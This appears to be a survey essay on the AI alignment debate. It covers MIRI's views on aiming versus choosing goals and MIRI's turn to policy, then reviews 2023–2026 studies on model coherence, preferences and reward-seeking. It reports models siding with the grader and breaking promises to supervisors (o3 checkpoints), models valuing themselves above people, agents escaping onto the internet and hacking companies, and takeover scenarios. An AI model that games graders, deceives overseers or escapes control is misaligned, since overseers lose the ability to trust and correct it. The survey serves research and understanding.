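One commenter cited the Wright brothers as a counterexample. According to the commenter, they mainly worked on building better gliders, collected their own data when they found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, and solved control quickly once they had a glider capable enough to learn on. People sometimes credit them instead with working out how to steer before they added an engine, while their rivals added engines and crashed. Soares agrees that alignment will be much easier to solve once there is a truly general AI to study, but he adds that it will also be much easier to destroy the world, a risk that glider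 experiments did not carry.

Soares also doubted that officials could tell a real solution from a fake one. He imagined one company boasting of how rarely its AI says bad words, another presenting tests in which its AI cannot yet deceive people, and a third arranging for its AIs to inform on each other. In this scenario, nobody with money or status argues that the work should wait because no one knows what is going on inside these systems. Even a good theory would have to work the first time an AI had a real chance to seize power. A town that makes Bob its pretend dictator learns little about what he would do with an army, because he knows the townspeople can still beat him up.

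Soares concluded that the world should stop building more powerful AI and find some other route to a good future, such as uploading (copying human minds into computers). His fallback was to make AI a science again, provided people could keep the science from causing a catastrophe first.

### Whether aiming first is safe

A reader of the January 2023 post agreed with what Soares had said but did not want people encouraged to solve the diamond problem. The reader thought it very dangerous to learn to give an AI a definite goal before knowing which goals would be good for humanity. Another reader answered that people who could aim an AI could at least give it a limited goal and keep it from taking over. The first reader expected them to try one "limited" goal after another, each more ambitious than the last, until something went wrong.

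A defender of working on aiming first argued that giving AIs limited goals would allow more time for research. An AI of nearly human ability could help with that research while people could still catch it deceiving them and it could not easily escape. The objector thought that knowing how to aim AIs would shorten this period, because an AI that pursues a particular goal in the real world is much more dangerous than an equally capable one that pursues nothing in particular. Unaimed AIs could therefore become smarter before they posed a threat.

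The objector's argument works only if unaimed AIs stay aimless. Soares expects them to sort out their kludges and end up pursuing something that nobody chose. If he is right, not knowing how to aim AIs only delays the danger. The objector's argument about the people involved is stronger. A method of aiming works for anyone who has it, so a plan to begin with one limited task depends on everyone with the method stopping there.

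### Roko's case for working on goals

In December 2023 Roko, who writes about AI risk on the same forums, complained that the word "alignment" obscured half of the subject, and proposed two words instead. "Aimability" meant creating AI that does what its developer, owner or user intends, for good or ill, and "goalcraft" meant working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. Roko compared lumping them together to putting the people who design car engines and the people who program satellite navigation into a single field called "Gud Car Studies".

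Roko thought that almost all technical alignment research was about aimability, because a newcomer can quickly improve some measurable score and publish a paper. Few people worked on goalcraft, which is deciding what goals a superintelligence should have. Roko blamed this partly on Yudkowsky's early decision to discourage discussion of life after superintelligence, because it would have turned into arguments about politics while the problem of control was still unsolved. Roko thought the decision was probably right at the time, but that by 2023 there was plenty of money and talent for control, and extremists might get to choose a superintelligence's goals because nobody more reasonable had prepared any.

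Roko says that nearly everyone works on aiming and Soares says that hardly anyone does, but they mean different things by it. In Roko's sense, a chatbot that does what its user asks is aimable. Soares wants an AI that pursues one chosen objective cleanly, and still does so after it has become far more capable and has examined its own drives. He counted much of the research that Roko had in mind as the study of "some local phenomenon of modern systems", with little bearing on the hard part. It is not surprising that Roko, who had a lower standard, found the problem well defined and fairly easy to make progress on.

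Roko and Soares also disagree about the facts. Roko thought it quite likely that Yudkowsky had overestimated how hard control is. If so, goals deserve more attention now, because somebody may soon have an obedient superintelligence and no good idea of what to ask for. But if Soares is right, even a finished theory of goals would be no use, because nobody could make an AI pursue them. Roko's favourite example of goalcraft was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. That proposal leaves most of the choosing to the AI, so the AI's makers would still have to get it to pursue the answer.

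### What GPT-4 changed

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that recent progress should make MIRI more optimistic. He distinguished three achievements: understanding human values, reliably reporting which outcomes people would count as good so that programmers could use the reports, and caring about bringing those outcomes about. An AI with only the first might lie about human values or stay silent. Barnett granted that MIRI had never expected understanding to be hard, and he did not argue that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. He argued that MIRI had expected reliable reporting, which it called "value identification", to be hard, and that GPT-4 could already do it nearly as well as an average person.

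Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He said that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and he thought the predictions helped about as much as good ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise.

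Another participant restated the dispute in a form that Barnett accepted. In this version, MIRI had argued that human values are complicated, so an AI is unlikely to end up caring about them by luck, but a programmer could now refer to them in a single instruction, "ask GPT what is good." A commenter on MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and it solves none of the alignment problem. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

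MIRI's earlier writings support the part of its reply about understanding. In the abstract of a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda includes the same warning and the familiar example of contraceptives.

But these writings also treat specifying the goal as hard. In the 2016 paper that Barnett quotes, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. The broom pursues its goal well, and the fault is in the instruction. Soares said in the same talk that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values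 and in making sure that the machine's search for actions really serves the learned values, without saying that either was the larger part.

MIRI correctly remembers what it said about AI understanding human values, but Barnett has good evidence that it used to emphasize the choice of goal more than it did in 2023. Rob Bensinger partly conceded this, writing that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, its term for getting a particular goal into an AI at all.

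Bensinger also expected understanding to come more easily than caring, because false beliefs lead an AI to make mistakes, and fixing the faulty reasoning behind them improves its work on other subjects too. An AI with the wrong goal may make no mistakes. For example, an AI might want to calculate digits of pi but guess that its programmers want diamonds, and believe that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants. Training will reward it exactly as it would an AI that loves diamonds. The commenter 1a3orn objected that trainers can penalise bad conduct as firmly as false beliefs, and in ever finer detail, so an AI that has learned not to lie can then learn that lying to Nazis is all right. This is a good answer about conduct, but it doesn't help with the AI that wants digits of pi, whose conduct gives trainers nothing to penalise.

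In the same discussion, Soares estimated that choosing a goal is less than 20% of the problem. The hard part of choosing, he said, is finding a goal that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it as far as it can, and a person's answers to moral dilemmas do not contain such a goal. He proposed testing whether a model could think deeply about the subject by training it only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition.

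Barnett's argument could be entirely correct without changing Soares's ranking, because it reduces the smaller part of the work. If aiming is 80 units of work and choosing falls from 20 to 10, the total drops by a tenth and aiming's share rises from 80% to about 89%. Barnett's other observation, that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, is a stronger challenge to Soares's view. When Barnett restated his argument a year later, he made this his main point and said that the old fear of an AI rigidly pursuing a badly worded goal was misguided when applied to current language models.

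### MIRI turns to politics

MIRI moved its effort away from aiming research, though someone who believed that aiming should come first might have expected it to put everything there. A December 2023 exchange about diamond factories helps explain why. In response to the advice to use the weakest sufficient AI for small, verifiable tasks, one participant said that this was just making reliable tools, and that tools do not need values. The commenter on MIRI's side, apparently Bensinger, was worried that less careful developers would use stronger systems as soon as they could, because they misunderstood the risk or had talked themselves out of caring. The commenter knew of no way to use AI to stop them that did not require a dangerously powerful system.

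In the 2022 survey, Soares made a similar objection to Eric Drexler's idea of dividing AI into separate, limited services. He expected that the services would either be too weak to matter or include one that posed the whole alignment problem.

The urgency of research on aiming AI depended partly on a judgement about politics. If governments could stop everyone from building dangerous AI, nobody would need a powerful AI to do it. In 2022 Soares did not think they could. In an imagined conversation with Andrew Critch, he said that the chance of cooperation between the leading AI companies had gone by late 2015 and that global regulation "can't be done", though he encouraged people to prove him wrong.

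MIRI had already begun to lose hope in its own research. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI started in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI began cutting its alignment work around then (MIRI, 2024). In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would probably put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said the halt should last "a very long time".

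Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers had estimated when human-level AI would arrive, and the median was nine years, while the theory Soares favoured was supposed to need a century.

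According to a footnote to the announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky went further and believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human minds first, perhaps by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This fits Soares's view of the problem, because a copied human mind would already have human motives, so nobody would need to install them. One commenter feared that even the nicest person, running as an upload for millions of subjective years, could accidentally destroy everyone else. Another thought uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away.

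A MIRI staff member also disagreed, arguing in another footnote that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted more technical work to support regulators and safety standards. A reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence and would only put people off technical research. Later in 2024, replying to a question from Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI still did some alignment work, "though much less than before".

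Soares's ranking stayed the same after the change of strategy. *The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025, divides alignment into outer alignment (roughly, picking the right goal) and inner alignment, and calls inner alignment "the more fundamental issue". It says developers are not on course for a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because they are nowhere near being able to make wishes with a superintelligence. Eight years earlier, Soares had introduced the danger with the broom, a story about a wish that went wrong.

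In 2025 MIRI wanted to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to align one. As a first step, it wanted governments to build an "off switch". This would involve tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI opposed a crash programme to solve alignment as an alternative to the halt, arguing that too few experts could recognise a bad proposal and that the people running the programme might have to reject every proposal they received. It thought the research could easily take several generations.

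Soares was still campaigning in September 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and asking readers to pass them on. They also reviewed the year's accidents, including AI agents at OpenAI that got out onto the internet and, in July, hacked other companies.

By 2026, people could reach similar priorities without sharing Soares's view of aiming. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expected superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slowed its development, and wanted a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He advised technical researchers outside the AI companies to measure how fast AI was progressing and how much of its own development it was automating, and to investigate incidents for evidence of danger. He wanted some people to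 keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrived soon anyway.

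## What trained models show about goals and consistency, 2023 to 2026

Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be messy inside and later ones to settle on some goal that nobody chose. Researchers can measure whether present models become more consistent as they become more capable, and whether training makes them pursue what their developers wanted, but no experiment on these models can show what goal a superintelligence would settle on.

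### The hot mess survey

In March 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned an assumption behind many fears about AI, that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal very consistently. He wrote that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they constantly sabotage themselves. He suspected that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory.

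He tested it with 14 volunteers he knew, all of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and institutions. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Neither group knew the hypothesis. In every category, the entries ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

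Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed widely, perhaps because the question had several parts. It asked how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising one fixed quantity, and how well it avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both. A large company with hundreds of aims does badly on the first, even if its departments work together smoothly. Readers suspected that the raters had largely ranked how easy each thing was to describe.

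An incoherent AI can also be dangerous if it is capable enough. Sohl-Dickstein allowed that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. In a made-up example, an agent with 10 units of capability and 90% coherence applies 9 units to its goals, while one with 100 units and 50% coherence applies 50. He also thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as Soares predicts.

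### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different tries. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if all the error is bias and 1 if all of it is variance.

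The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

Their clearest result was that, on all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning often means that a question is hard, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

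The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3, another open model family, showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

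In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. If powerful AIs developed in the same order, aiming them would be easier than Soares thinks. But every training example pointed these networks towards a single target, and they had no other drives that could compete with it.

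Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary for a wider audience, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They also warn there that AIs may still consistently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them to have.

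### What the measure misses

Critics pointed out that error-incoherence doesn't measure how large the errors are. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, so its total error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. A better model has a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second model isn't more of a mess in the ordinary sense, because its total error is a hundredth of the first model's and its answers vary less.

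One critic also accused the researchers of stressing the cases where larger models did worse, since in most comparisons error-incoherence stayed flat or fell with size. Another doubted the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question, because on some questions any model that thinks for a long time may come across more plausible wrong answers.

The researchers revised their summary in response. One of them conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated tries. Another argued that measured trends in errors are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

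In October 2026, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the raw data and found a more serious problem. In the multiple-choice tests behind the results on size, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum score of 1, because its only mistake differs from its usual answer, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

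This can make a model look worse as it improves. Imagine a small model that always gives the same wrong answer to five questions out of ten and slips on the other five 20% of the time. Its score is 1/6, or about 0.17. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and slips on the other nine 10% of the time, so it scores 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The larger model slips half as often on the questions it knows, yet its score is nearly three times as high. Graham and colleagues used four measures of inconsistency that are more ordinary than this score, and all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of the three open families.

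The finding about size therefore gives little support to the hot mess theory. This criticism weakens the finding about long reasoning less. The flaw raises scores when accuracy is high, and models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, so the flaw would tend to hide that trend.

Hägele and colleagues had also done their tests in the summer of 2025, on models current at the time. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the much newer Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The questions were clear and had high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as what the model would do if it could secretly copy itself to outside servers. A model that divided its answers evenly between two positions would score 2 on a question, and the average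 score was about 1.06. The researchers warn that their test catches only glaring contradictions and that a good score does not prove a model coherent.

Models given extra training on one narrow kind of example did much worse. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and described itself in five incompatible ways. Another, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often said it was Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?" The training had made the model bring up Hitler everywhere without giving it a stable identity. Soares would expect something like this from training that rewards or copies outputs. For some other models, though, mixing in ordinary examples restored consistency.

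Working agents show a similar link between ability and consistency. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), the most accurate of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also varied its actions least when it repeated a task. Task difficulty explains part of the link, because agents do easy tasks both more accurately and more consistently.

None of these tests can confirm or refute Soares's prediction about reflection. Inconsistent errors fit his picture of early minds as piles of kludges. But the tests record what a model does, not why, so many drives that together led to the same wrong action every time would count as bias, just as a single wrong goal would. The tests are also weak evidence about a mind that has not yet examined its own drives.

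### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Preferences offer a more direct way to look for something like a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly and swapped the order of the options. Then they tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale of value. In their model, each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

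P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the gap in value into a probability between 0 and 1. A good fit means that one ranking, with some noise, explains the model's choices. The fit improved as models grew. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and for the largest this happened in under 1% of the sampled triples.

Some of these preferences were alarming, and in some cases models valued themselves above people. This looks like the outcome Soares fears, in which models develop consistent values that nobody chose. Yet Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. This is modest evidence that models can be aimed, at least in their stated preferences.

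The preferences may be less solid than they look. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers added a neutral option to such forced choices, and GPT-4o chose it every time. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether preferences carry over to slightly different options. The researchers took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome when that outcome is made more attractive.

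The standard GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 41.3% of comparisons, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54.1%. The test is strict, since a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Letting the models reason first made them more coherent, raising the figures to 58.6% and 74.3%, though the smaller model still did better. The improvement from reasoning weakly supports Soares's prediction, but reasoning about one choice is very different from resolving conflicts between one's drives.

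Developers may train models to be consistent rather than wait to see whether consistency emerges. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, note that some training already teaches models to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of a prompt changes. They expect long tasks to add to the pressure toward consistency, because an agent has to respond sensibly to one setback after another. Models' personas still drift over long conversations.

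### Pleasing the grader

A model can consistently pursue the wrong goal. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one whose goal is to get high scores from the grader.

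Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that the company's leaders prefer single ones, and the other was taught the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the marks it was taught the grader prefers, the model follows the grader over the company's leaders. The documents gave the two opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might take it to be everyone's.

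They applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and the law. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

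The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of changing the model's beliefs thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

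This is better evidence for Soares than the hot mess results are. Training did make the model's behaviour depend more on something stable, but that was the grader's approval rather than the developers' wishes. This resembles Yudkowsky's old worry that a system rewarded through a signal will come to pursue the signal. The result has limits, since OpenAI's released models also receive safety training, and Højmark and colleagues cannot tell whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, safety training that relies on graders could teach such a model what graders approve of without changing why it seeks their approval.

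### The optimists' case

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope, who had proposed shard theory with Turner, criticized the idea of testing alignment with strange targets. He argued that no upbringing could produce a person who cared only about duplicating a strawberry, so a method that could do this to an AI would have to work quite differently from the way people acquire values. He also argued that some targets are harder to hit than others, because deep learning works best where there are plenty of examples, and there are far more examples of people acting on human values than of people copying strawberries cell by cell.

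If Pope is right, we can learn little from failure on the diamond problem about whether developers can train a decent assistant. The success of chatbots since then supports him, at least on behaviour. The o3 results show why good behaviour may not be enough, because examples of honest conduct can also teach a model to be honest only when it expects someone to reward it.

Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution. He argued that natural selection shaped the brain's learning process and rewards, while people's values come from what they learn during their lives. People like ice cream, for example, because they ate it and enjoyed it. On this view, the lesson for developers is the fairly ordinary one that they should not reward an AI for behavior they do not want.

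Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book revived the argument in a stronger form. They argue that present methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. The world such an AI would choose, if it had the power, would contain almost nothing that people value. They expect a superintelligence to have that power, and to take over and make that world.

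The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that strange motivations can still generalize safely enough, just as an image classifier with a very odd concept of a cat can still be right about nearly every photograph. In his view, an AI needs to keep following instructions and refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets. It does not need drives that would produce a good world if it pursued them without limit.

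This makes the target much easier to hit than Soares's single, cleanly pursued objective. But, as Soares warned in 2023, one of the situations the AI meets may be its first real opportunity to take over, which its developers cannot safely rehearse. The late version of o3 is a small example of this difficulty. Its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, and a test that never changed that belief would have missed how much.
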